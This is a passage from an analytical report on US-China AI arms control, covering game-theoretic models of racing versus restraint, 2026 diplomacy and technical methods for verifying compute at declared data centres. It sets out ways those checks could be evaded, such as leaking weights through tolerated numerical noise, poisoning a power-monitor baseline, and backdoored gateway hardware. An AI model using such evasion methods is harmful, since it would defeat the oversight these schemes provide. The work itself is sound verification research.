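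They also show why deeper agreements need more enforcement, using a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of retaliation can support a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation supports a cut of only about 37%, because the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of the treaty as cuts deepen. In the notation used here, T − C grows faster than C − R, which raises q*. A record of compliance with loose limits on AI would therefore be weak evidence that the same inspections could sustain tight ones.

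Testing the two readings requires estimating what each state would have done without the treaty. The Chayeses would expect many deep agreements that states keep without any threat of punishment, while Downs and colleagues would expect such agreements to be rare or badly kept, and enforcement to grow as the rules get stricter. The history of trade fits the second view, because when governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created a stronger system for authorising retaliation. The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain, because they made large cuts with no special provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede this, but reply that the apparent depth of those treaties depends on what the Soviet Union, which was breaking up, would have done without them.

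Violations are also informative, because they are less affected by states choosing easy treaties. If cheating comes mostly from confusion or incapacity, better procedures should fix it. Downs and colleagues find too many plainly deliberate violations for that explanation. For example, the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than Japan had announced under the naval agreements of the 1920s.

Downs and colleagues' most useful example for compute is the regulation of oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, with little success. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which were expensive but easy to check. Ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues credit the penalties,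 but ports could use them only because inspectors could see the equipment the rule required. For the same reason, rules about chips might be easier to enforce than rules about what AI developers do with them.

A cap on training runs would need the same kind of test. Suppose the cap was 10²⁷ operations and a country's largest planned run was half that size. Nobody would learn anything from that country's compliance. Better evidence would come from a developer that had already bought the chips for a run of 10²⁸ operations and then cancelled it. If its government had enforced the cap without expecting retaliation for cheating, that would support the confidence argument, whereas if governments complied only when a rival was ready to retaliate, that would support the deterrence argument. Selection removes much of the historical evidence that people might offer for either argument, though it doesn't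 refute them.

### Politics between and within governments

Payoff tables treat each government as a single player and leave out how two governments would divide the gains from a deal. Friedman focuses on these omissions in arguing that Plan A confuses being able to see and count AI activity with being able to reach an agreement about it. Friedman grants that the United States and China could both fear uncontrolled AI, but they could still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sees whose research, and who inspects sites linked to the military. Plan A would appeal to China because it offers access to algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman thinks Washington would reject the plan for those same reasons, while Beijing would see any deal that preserved the American lead as containment.

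Conflicting expectations about a race can block an agreement. Suppose restraint would be worth 100 in total to the two countries, and both expect a race to leave the United States with 60 and China with 20. Any deal that gives the United States between 60 and 80 and China the rest suits both. If instead the Americans expect to get 75 from a race and the Chinese expect to get 40, no division will satisfy both, because their minimum demands add up to 115. Monitoring would not help, since they would have no deal to monitor. Exchanging information beforehand might help if they disagreed mainly about how much compute each had, but it would help less if they disagreed about whose researchers were better.

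Friedman also doubts that either government could carry out its part. The American president would need to command private companies, a power that Congress, the courts and the states would all contest. The Chinese Communist Party would need to allow independent audits and honest disclosure of work linked to the military. Plan A "effectively assigns both countries the strongest characteristics of both systems", Friedman writes. The plan would also have governments declare and refit about 99% of the world's AI compute in roughly three years, using verification tools that are largely unfinished by the project's own assessment.

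Friedman argues that Plan A's threat of mutual compute destruction could help to end the deal it is supposed to keep stable. Unlike nuclear missiles that can survive a first strike, data centres are open to seizure by a rival. In a crisis or a false alarm, a government might attack or destroy them early for fear of losing the chance. Friedman is persuasive about how much Plan A assumes, but offers little direct evidence of what either government would accept.

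Doubts about verification can also be a pretext. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a Cold War study from a Swedish peace research institute, found that political change was much more likely to alter attitudes to verification than the reverse. When the Reagan administration called a ban on anti-satellite weapons unverifiable, many of the officials who opposed the ban objected to having any such ban. President Nixon had earlier told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed banning missiles with multiple warheads, a condition the Soviets were very unlikely to accept. Better inspection tools would have removed one of these officials' arguments but given them no reason to agree. Vice President Vance's worry that China might not pause could be the real obstacle to an American pause or a pretext for not pausing.

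Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go further and reject AI arms control altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They expect China to cheat while American law holds American companies to the rules, and they think China wants an agreement because it is behind. They also argue, in a passage they say the AI model Claude largely drafted, that the "count-and-cap" methods of arms control were made for weapons and do not suit a general-purpose technology. The same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector would find the same inventory in either case.

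That example counts strongly against a treaty on how people use AI. It counts less against a cap on training, which would apply when a model is created, however people used it later. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also needs much of the checking they dismiss. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips, cloud access and the tools to make chips, and they complain that current controls leak badly. To stop the leaks, someone would have to count chips, trace them and find out who was using them. Their prediction that China would cheat is a stronger objection, but it applies to a deal without a credible response to cheating, which the deterrence argument also rejects.

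### What verification could still make easier

Governments' interest in restraint would probably have to come from something other than verification. Downs and colleagues emphasize punishment, but they also say that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. A serious accident, or new evidence that AI was harder to control than governments had thought, might change their incentives more than any inspection system could.

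If that happened, what they could do about it would depend partly on what could be verified by then. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) make this more modest case in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from an Oxford University research group. They compare the deals that states can't reach without verification to mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, and argue that better tools give governments more options. They judge that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after a few years of serious work. They reach this judgement even on the pessimistic assumptions that developers can train large models across many small sites and that algorithms improve quickly. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain very hard to verify. The report makes all of this conditional on political will.

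The delay matters because political will may not last. If an accident persuaded two governments to restrain themselves for two years, but the tools took four years to build, the opportunity would pass. Work can start before anyone agrees on a treaty. Daley points to an international group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the verification system for the nuclear test ban. AI is moving too quickly to take that long, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially or in parallel national programmes.

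Better tools can also reduce the burden of inspection, which takes money, slows computing and exposes secrets. Daley warns that demands for more certainty can make the exposure worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side and mutual racing is worth 1, so a deal is worth signing only if the burden of inspection is less than 2 for each side. A method that cut that burden from 2.5 to 0.5 would make a deal possible, even if neither government valued restraint more than before. Less burdensome inspection also leaves more gains to divide, though Friedman is right that inspection can't repair an unacceptable division of them.

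Governments could also begin with a less demanding arrangement, such as the "reciprocal warning" that Daley proposes. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above an agreed size and let the other monitor it, but neither would have to limit its development. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep records that are hard to alter. A jointly run technical body would compare these records with chip counts and ask for access if something looked wrong. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

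This requires only that both governments dislike surprise. Daley thinks they might if both expected development to continue, if neither thought a small lead would become a lasting monopoly, and if an emergency effort to catch up would cost more than secrecy was worth. In deadlock, the leading government would still refuse. Warning could also speed up a race between governments that wanted one, since each would know at once when the other started a large run and could rush to match it. In an assurance game it would have the opposite effect, because a government that saw no large runs under way could hold back without having to guess what the other was doing.

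Friedman attacks Plan A but supports similar first steps, including mutual notification, controlled access to declared civilian clusters, and concessions that either side could reverse. By the standard of Downs and colleagues, such agreements are shallow, and years of perfect compliance would not show that either government was willing to give up anything important. Governments could learn more by tightening the terms gradually, first requiring notice of large runs, then delays, and eventually limits below what their developers had planned.

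## Whether rival governments prefer mutual restraint

A government that saw its rival slow down could slow down too, or use the opportunity to pull ahead. Its choice depends on how it weighs the benefits of finishing first against the danger of hurrying. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, reduces this comparison to a single inequality. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks that matter to an economy or a military.

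### The prize and the danger

The model starts as a single-shot game like the earlier ones, in which two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that takes resources away from reducing risk. One of them will certainly build AGI. Restraint here only means racing more carefully, which is much less than most treaty proposals ask for. Four quantities determine the payoffs:

- F is what a country gets from building AGI first.
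- L is what it gets from coming second and adopting what the other has built.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still finishes first against an accelerating rival. It is less than one half.
- c is the cost to each country of the added danger if either of them accelerates.

If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. In the letters used for the earlier games, the payoffs are:

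- both restrain: C = (F + L)/2
- race alone: T = (1 − x)F + xL − c
- both race: R = (F + L)/2 − c
- restrain alone: S = xF + (1 − x)L − c

Which game this is depends on whether T or C is larger, and the difference between them is

T − C = (0.5 − x)(F − L) − c

The term (0.5 − x)(F − L), or g, is what a country can expect to gain by accelerating, before counting the danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if g is greater than c, and an assurance game, in which mutual restraint can be stable, if g is less than c. The loss from restraining while the rival races, R − S, also equals g.

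Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the country that builds it first and 40 to the other, and a country that keeps to the baseline pace against an accelerating rival has a 30% chance of winning. Then g is 0.2 × 60, or 12.

| | Danger costs 8 | Danger costs 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain (C) | 70 | 70 |
| Race alone (T) | 74 | 66 |
| Both race (R) | 62 | 54 |
| Restrain alone (S) | 50 | 42 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |

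The thresholds from the earlier games simplify here. In the assurance game, each side's confidence in the other must be at least p* = g/c, which is 3/4 in the example. In the prisoner's dilemma, the chance of catching and answering a breakout must be at least q* = 1 − c/g, or 1/3.

Both thresholds depend on the ratio of g to c, so a large prize alone does not determine which game the countries are in. An official who says that AGI will decide the balance of power is describing a large gap between F and L, but the danger may be just as large. Katzke and Futerman, in arguing for a trust dilemma, in effect claim that c grows at least as fast as the prize. Abraham and colleagues treat the two as independent and list a possible link as a topic for later models.

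The model also treats the countries as equals, so mutual restraint is always better than mutual racing, by exactly c, and deadlock cannot occur. It further assumes that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country whose rival is already racing can't make itself safer by holding back. If a second racer raised c from 8 to 22, mutual racing would be worth 48, less than the 50 from restraining alone. The game would then be chicken, in which each country prefers to hold back if its rival races but hopes the rival gives way first.

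### When governments can choose again

Governments revise their plans as research advances, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose in successive rounds. The usual theory of repeated games doesn't quite fit, because AGI's arrival ends the game. In each round, AGI has a fixed probability k of not arriving. If it doesn't arrive, the countries collect an interim return from ordinary AI progress and go on to another round.

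Suppose first that each country picks one pace and keeps it until the end. If k is 0.8, each can expect four interim returns before AGI arrives, since k/(1 − k) is 4. In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing alone gains 4 points when AGI arrives, so mutual restraint is stable only if it yields over 1 point more per round than racing alone does before then. That could happen if, for example, haste led to accidents that drove away customers, but a country that races alone could just as easily earn more before AGI.

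A country that can react to its rival does much better. Under a strategy called a grim trigger, both countries show restraint until one accelerates, and then both race for good. Suppose interim returns are the same at either pace. A country that breaks the agreement then gets T if AGI arrives before its rival reacts, which has probability 1 − k, and otherwise gets R. When k is 0.8, its expected payoff is 64.4, compared with 70 from restraint. Restraint is stable as long as k is greater than 1/3.

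That is the same number as q*, for the same reason. In this version, k is the chance that the other side can still answer a breakout in time. A round is therefore as long as it takes to notice the breakout and react, and slow detection lowers k. The model probably overstates how easy restraint would be to sustain, because acceleration in the model changes who wins but does not bring AGI closer. A real breakout would bring AGI closer, leaving the other side less time to respond.

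Abraham and colleagues conclude that verification matters in either game, which is consistent with both the confidence argument and the deterrence argument. But they assume throughout that both countries agree about the prize and the danger, and that neither starts ahead.

### Why leaders and followers want different deals

Suppose instead that one country has a 90% chance of finishing first if both race. If the danger of racing subtracts 8 points from each country's result, the leader expects 86 points from an open race and the follower expects 38. An agreement that let the follower draw level would give each of them 70. The follower would gladly sign, but the leader would lose 16 points. The leader would therefore be in a deadlock, preferring an open race to mutual restraint, unless the danger subtracted more than 24 points.

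The leader's problem gets worse if it expects to keep its advantage indefinitely, because then L is small and the prize for staying ahead is large. The leader also loses more from openness than the follower does, since it has more to reveal. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of American technology controls, describes a dispute in Washington over whether recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, would produce such a lasting advantage. Some officials and companies think that fully automated research would give the front-runner a decisive lead, and that the United States has only a short time to use its advantage in compute. Others, including Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, expect just another step in AI's normal development. Those who expect a decisive lead also tend to think the technology is more dangerous, so their beliefs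 raise both g and c.

A deal could instead preserve the leader's 90% chance and remove only the danger. The leader would then get 94 and the follower 46, and both would be better off than in a race. But the follower has to agree that its chance of winning is only 10%. If it thinks it would win an open race 30% of the time, it expects 50 from racing and will refuse the deal. It may also care about more than its chance of winning a single prize. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place.

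The two governments may also value the prize differently. Abraham and colleagues cite signs that the United States concentrates on building the most advanced models while China concentrates on spreading and using them. If second place were worth 80 to China instead of 40, China's g would be only 4, and with the danger at 8, China would be in an assurance game. The United States, with the original values, would still be in a prisoner's dilemma. Better information could not produce a truce, because China would learn that the United States intended to race. Only the threat of a response could restrain the United States.

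### Sharing the leader's technology

A leader can make restraint worthwhile for a follower by sharing technology in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a deal in which the follower gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares its other discoveries. Its example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounce nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

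In their model, two countries build up stocks of knowledge over time. Research succeeds at random, so neither knows when it will make the next advance. Each discovery benefits its owner, but some turn out to harm both countries. The country that first reaches transformative AI receives a large prize, and the other suffers a loss. In every period, the leader can share some of what it has learned.

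Stafford and Trager find that paying a rival to stop racing often fails, though it would be simpler than sharing knowledge. If the leader pays a lump sum, the follower can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it has a reason to stop once its lead is too large for the follower to catch up. The follower foresees this and refuses the deal at the start. Sharing knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, and that threat gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the deal. It also reduces duplicated research and lets the follower avoid the leader's mistakes.

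The bargain depends on how far the follower trails the leader. Stafford and Trager find that when the prize for finishing first is large, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A follower that has almost caught up has too good a chance of winning to stand aside, while one far behind poses too little threat for the leader to need to share anything. When ordinary advances in AI are worth little, though, a distant follower may be willing to drop out.

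Neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly, because a leader that hid a discovery would probably have to give up the products it could have made from it. The two sides would still have to agree on what to hand over. Stafford and Trager suggest either all research up to a certain date or a schedule of named milestones. Their deal also leaves the leader in front, so it answers Goldstein and Salib's objection only to the extent that China would accept second place if it stayed close behind.

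### Threatening to slow the follower

Goldstein and Salib propose that the United States be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development, to pressure China into a deal that slows both countries.

In the example, suppose both sides believe the leader would win an open race 70% of the time, so racing is worth 74 points to the leader and 50 to the follower. A throttle that raised the leader's chance to 90% would cut the follower's payoff from racing to 38 and make it accept terms it would otherwise refuse. But the leader's payoff would rise to 86, so it would demand better terms. An agreement would save the two countries a combined 16 points with or without the throttle, so the threat makes the follower need an agreement more but doesn't increase the gains to be shared. The threat can produce a mutual slowdown only if the leader is willing to accept less than it could get by carrying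 it out.

Chip controls are the most obvious way to slow a rival. Rhodium Group projects that strict enforcement would double the ratio of American compute to the compute available to Chinese companies in 2027, from 6 to 12. By 2030 the ratio would be 17 if China's chip production grew slowly, but only 5 if it grew quickly. If Washington instead let Chinese companies rent compute through large American cloud providers, the ratio would fall from a peak of 7 in 2027 to between 3 and 5 in 2030. The threat of strict controls would therefore be much less effective if China learned to make enough good chips, and the threat gives China a reason to do so.

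The two remedies also interfere with each other. If the United States used the throttle, the gap would widen, and Stafford and Trager's model implies that a leader far enough ahead stops wanting to share. The threat of a throttle is therefore most compatible with a technology-sharing deal when the United States doesn't have to carry it out. Stafford and Trager's gap is in knowledge and Rhodium Group's is in compute, so the limits of one can't be inferred from the other.

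### What governments said and did in 2026

Vice President Vance's worry that China might not pause fits either game. It has been just as hard to tell which game describes Chinese officials' preferences. When the heads of several leading American AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

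The next day Guo was more conciliatory. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that Guo called for prompt safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control, and said that China gave equal weight to development and security. Guo also said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. China had published a new version of its AI safety framework the day before. Either a government that wanted mutual restraint or one that suspected American companies of trying to freeze their lead could have said all of this. Neither statement included an offer to slow down.

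Later that month Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence". The Trump administration uses that term for AI in general, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not necessarily about AI that surpasses people. Two days after the Chinese announcement, a reporter asked Guo whether the dialogue was sufficient for governing AI worldwide. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), Guo said China was willing to keep talking to the United States but again gave the UN the main role.

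Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports an interview after the meeting in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. Bessent also said American laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the military understanding will work. The understanding also does not limit how capable either country's AI may become. A government determined to win the race could agree to it without giving up anything it wanted, since few generals would want to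 lose control of their forces.

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over chips and export controls were still open when the leaders met. Days earlier, the US Commerce Department had issued what Rhodium Group calls its biggest technology control of Trump's second term. The rule restricts Chinese developers' access to American compute in overseas data centres, requires licences for five countries from which chips might reach China, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips that it is still allowed to buy under licence, which Bessent attributed to China's effort to build up its own chip industry.

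Both governments gave something up to take these actions, which makes the actions better evidence than speeches, but they are mainly evidence of distrust. An American government would restrict China's access to chips whether it wanted to dominate AI or wanted to slow down but feared being overtaken. Rhodium Group reports that some supporters of tighter controls make the second argument. But a government that preferred mutual restraint would use the time it gained to slow its own laboratories, or would tell China what it had to do to have the controls relaxed. Bessent named no such condition in the interview.

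Others have tried to draw the United States and China into a broader arrangement. Britain has proposed a "Manchester Compact" to keep AI under human control, and the UN Secretary-General has called for a global framework to manage its risks. Both proposals could give Washington and Beijing something to sign, but they include little detail on what either government would give up. The incident channel is also modest, but it suggests that both governments dislike surprises, and Daley's warning scheme relies on that. Trump and Xi planned to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, in Miami.

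### Conduct that would reveal a preference for restraint

The best evidence of whether a government prefers mutual restraint is how it acts once it knows its rival has held back. If China verifiably postponed a large training run by three months, the United States could postpone one of its own at little risk. It would do so in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma without enforcement it would use the three months to pull ahead.

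Someone has to go first, though, and a government can try to show its sincerity by making a sacrifice. The sacrifice has to be surprisingly large. Suppose two governments value the prize as in the earlier table, but one puts the danger at 8 and the other at 16. The first would exploit a trusting rival. Being trusted is worth 12 points to it, because it gets 74 from racing alone instead of 62 from an open race. The second would keep its word, and being trusted is worth 16 points to it, because it gets 70 instead of 54. Both would give up 5 points to win the other side's trust, so a rival couldn't tell from a sacrifice that small which government was sincere. Only the sincere one would give up 14. In general, the sacrifice has to be greater than g and less than c.

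None of the steps either government took in 2026 looks like a sacrifice of that kind. The United States would make one by sharing research that China could use to catch up, or by imposing a binding limit on American companies before China had agreed to one. China might make one by accepting a ceiling on training while still behind, or by letting foreign inspectors into its largest data centres without demanding the same access at once. Even without a sacrifice, a specific offer would be informative if the other side could accept it immediately, because a government that secretly wanted to race would risk having to accept inspections it did not want.

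Small reciprocal steps are safer than a large sacrifice, but a government that meant to cheat could match every step and wait to abandon restraint until more was at stake. Its compliance with a three-month delay would not show how it would behave if it were close to building AGI.

Inspections reduce the sacrifice a government must make to prove it is sincere, because they reduce what a government that planned to cheat would gain from being trusted. If inspectors would catch one breakout in four, early enough for the other side to respond, that gain would fall from 12 points to 9. Once the chance of catching a breakout in time passes one in three, the government that planned to cheat also does better by keeping the agreement. Its rival then has less need to know its secret preference and much more need to know how well the inspections work.

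## How claims about declared computers are checked

Inspections are most likely to work at data centres that both sides already know about. The verifier knows roughly how many chips are there, and the prover has reported what those chips are doing. Finding data centres that a government has not declared requires different tools.

Baker and colleagues divide the work at known sites into three claims for the verifier to confirm:

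- The chips really did the work that the prover declared.
- The declared work follows the rules. A developer might truthfully report releasing a model and hope that nobody notices it lacked a required approval.
- The chips did no other large-scale work.

A cheater will look for the weakest check, so Baker and colleagues treat a system's chance of catching a violation as roughly the chance at its weakest point. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of false reports and 95% of honest reports of forbidden work, but only 20% of unreported work. The system would then catch about 20% of violations. That would not deter a cheater in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where the threshold for deterrence was a one-in-three chance of being caught.

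The reports would have to cover model weights, training data and code, which a rival would want to steal. Baker and colleagues suggest examining them in a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that both sides guard. The verifier supplies and secures the machines, so it can trust their results. The prover controls all communication with the outside and searches people as they leave, so it knows that only a very short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", gets out. The verifier can also run safety tests on a declared model there, which is most of what the second claim requires. The first and third claims are harder to confirm.

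### Recording traffic and re-running a sample

The simplest way to check whether a computer did what its owner reports is to repeat some of the work. Network taps, which copy the data passing along a cable, record a random sample of the traffic between the machines. The prover keeps a record of every job, including the model, the input and the output. The verifier picks some of these records at random, and the prover delivers the data behind them to the trusted cluster, which repeats the work. The cluster reports only whether the results match the records and the tapped traffic.

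The verifier can check training in the same way if the developer saves snapshots of the model's weights during the run. The cluster starts from one snapshot, repeats a stretch of training with the declared data and code, and checks whether the resulting weights are close to the next snapshot.

If a share f of the records is false, a record chosen at random is true with probability 1 − f, and n of them are all true with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

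1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share of records that are false | Re-runs for a 1/3 chance of detection | Re-runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 29 |
| 1% | 41 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 406 | 2,995 |

In an example from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 3,200 re-runs would have a 96% chance of exposing a prover that misreports one record in 1,000. The total number of records barely affects this chance, so a huge data centre needs no larger a sample than a small one.

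A forbidden training run would usually be much easier to find than that. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days. If a data centre with 100,000 chips disguised such a run as something else, 29% of its reported work would be false, and ten re-runs would have a 97% chance of including some of it. The verifier would have to sample records in proportion to their chip-hours, because otherwise the prover could put all the false work into a few very large records.

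An honest prover can also fail the test. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. In a language model, a tiny difference can change one word of the output and then every word after it. If each re-run of honest work had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, an audit of 3,200 records would have a 96% chance of accusing an honest prover at least once. The verifier therefore has to allow small differences, or the prover has to use software that gives exactly the same result every time. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published such software and reports little loss of speed.

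Some tests can detect a different model despite the noise. Activation-DiFR, a method listed by the research training programme MATS, compresses a model's internal calculations into short fingerprints and compares them. Two tokens (words or parts of words) of output are enough for it to detect that a provider has secretly rounded the model's weights to 4-bit numbers, a common way to save money. Given one altered and one unaltered output, it ranks the altered one as more suspicious over 99.9% of the time.

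The verifier also needs chips it trusts to re-run the computations on. If it uses the same kind as the prover, a hidden flaw in the design could make false results look right. The verifier could instead use other hardware and imitate the AI chip in software, but an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that this would cost about 10,000 times as much as using the chip. It would be cheaper for the prover to convert its code to run on the verifier's chips, though the results would then match only approximately.

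Amodo's pilot works this way but covers only one rack of chips. Baker and colleagues warn that tapping every link in a large cluster would require redesigning some of the hardware that connects the chips, which is proprietary and sometimes comes in the same package as the chip. Taps further from the chips are easier to install but miss more of the traffic.

### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

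Sampling can't find a job that the prover left out of its records. The main proposal in the June 2026 fingerprinting paper is to monitor the boundary of the data centre instead of the individual chips, which makes such omissions harder.

A gateway sits on every cable between the data centre and the outside world and calculates a hash for each batch of traffic. A hash is a short string of digits that would change completely if anyone altered the data, and it doesn't reveal what the data were. The gateway sends only the hashes to the verifier, and the prover has to store the traffic for as long as the agreement requires. The verifier can later choose some hashes and demand the matching data, which a trusted cluster uses to re-run the computation. The prover can't substitute innocent-looking data, because the hash would be different, and it can't pretend the traffic never existed, because the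 verifier already has the hash.

Whichever side builds the gateway could hide a harmful function in a processor. The paper cites a 2026 survey of chip-making which concluded that no single inspection technique could rule this out against a capable state. The design therefore lets each side supply its own processors and watch the other's. Each side watches through passive optical splitters, which contain no electronics and divide a beam of light in two. The prover receives a copy of everything that goes to the verifier, so it can recompute the hashes and confirm that the message contains nothing else. The verifier can check the prover's components in the same way.

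Some parts of ordinary network traffic must contain unpredictable numbers for security, and whoever chose those numbers could use them to send secret messages. The two sides therefore choose them together. Each locks in a number before seeing the other's, both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them. The result is random as long as at least one side chose randomly. The gateway also releases traffic on a fixed schedule, so its timing carries as little information as possible.

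A hidden training run could still take place inside the building. The gateway is supposed to stop the finished model from getting out, and a prover that answered customers' questions with it would risk failing a re-run. But the prover could smuggle data out through the small differences that re-running tolerates. The paper estimates this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 chips running at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to remove a one-terabyte model in under three days. Reducing the leak a hundredfold would extend that to about 230 days. Exactly reproducible software would therefore do more to reduce the leak than further improvements to the gateway.

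Nobody had built the gateway when the paper came out, but its parts are available, and a demonstration should cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The design also assumes that data can leave only through the cables, which guards, cameras and shielding would have to ensure.

### Measuring the current that chips draw

A chip's pattern of electricity use depends on what it is doing, and a verifier can measure this pattern without seeing any data. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by a graphics processor (GPU), the usual kind of AI chip, while it was idle, training a model or running inference. Kimpson measured the current with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable.

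Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to only the idle and inference recordings, which stood for permitted work. The model raised an alarm for anything sufficiently unlike them, so the verifier doesn't need examples of forbidden training or a list of the ways a cheater might hide it. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a test of continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 episodes of training mixed in with declared inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

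One alarm every 8.8 hours sounds tolerable for a single chip. But if 10,000 chips each raised alarms independently at that rate, the verifier would get

10,000 × 24 / 8.8 ≈ 27,000 false alarms a day

and nobody could investigate them all. The true rate could also be very different, because the estimate rests on a single alarm. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 700 to 150,000 alarms a day.

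The verifier could look for many alarms occurring at once instead of investigating each one. If 10,000 chips produced 27,000 false alarms a day, that would be about 19 a minute. A training run on 1,000 of those chips would add about 500 alarms within three seconds if detection were as quick as in Kimpson's test. The method works only if false alarms are independent. If the operator installed a new model or a software update everywhere at the same time, thousands of chips might set off false alarms together.

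A more serious weakness is the reference recording, which defines what permitted work looks like. An incomplete recording is easy to notice because it causes false alarms. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is making the recording, the monitor will treat training as normal. It can then miss hidden training later without raising any alarms on permitted work, so the verifier has no sign that the check has failed.

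The verifier would need independent evidence of what the chip was doing during the recording. It could supply the work for a chip it had inspected, or re-run a sample of the recorded jobs. Current sensors are therefore most useful alongside a method that examines the data. The sensors could monitor every chip continuously, while the verifier occasionally re-ran jobs to confirm that the baseline for normal work was correct.

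### Cryptographic proofs of inference

Re-running requires the prover to bring its model to a room that the verifier helps to guard, whereas a cryptographic proof would let the prover keep the model on its own premises. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a prototype called FlashProve and suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with rules on pacing AI.

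The developer first publishes a commitment, a cryptographic seal that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. When the model answers a request, the developer also produces a proof, a file showing that the answer follows from the request and the sealed weights. Anyone who has the seal, the request, the answer and the proof can check this on an ordinary computer. The proof is "zero-knowledge", meaning it reveals nothing about the weights except that they produce this answer to this request.

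Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports results for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. One Nvidia H100 chip could prove about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was 18.78 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to check. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, gives nearly the same range, 71 to 93 times, and explains that the comparison is with the time taken to read in a prompt.

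If proofs take 72 times as much compute as the original work, a developer that used 10,000 chips to serve customers would need another 720,000 to prove everything those chips did. But a verifier needs proofs for only a sample of requests. Proving 3,200 requests of 1,024 tokens each would take one H100 about eight hours, however many requests the data centre had handled, so the compute needed for proofs is not the main obstacle to auditing a model of this size.

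A bigger obstacle is that FlashProve's proofs cover a slightly different model from the one customers use. The proofs need exact integer arithmetic, so the system replaces the model with a close imitation that uses only integers. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that the most likely next token differed between the imitation and the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. An honest developer might therefore be unable to prove that its model produced some of its real answers, unless it also served the imitation to customers.

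By default, FlashProve also checks only one token, the one most likely to follow the text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer by a looser standard. Solberg built a competing system, Sable, which proves the whole answer, including the random choices that make a chatbot's replies vary. Its proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the inference. They are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them could reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable is meant for models whose weights are public.

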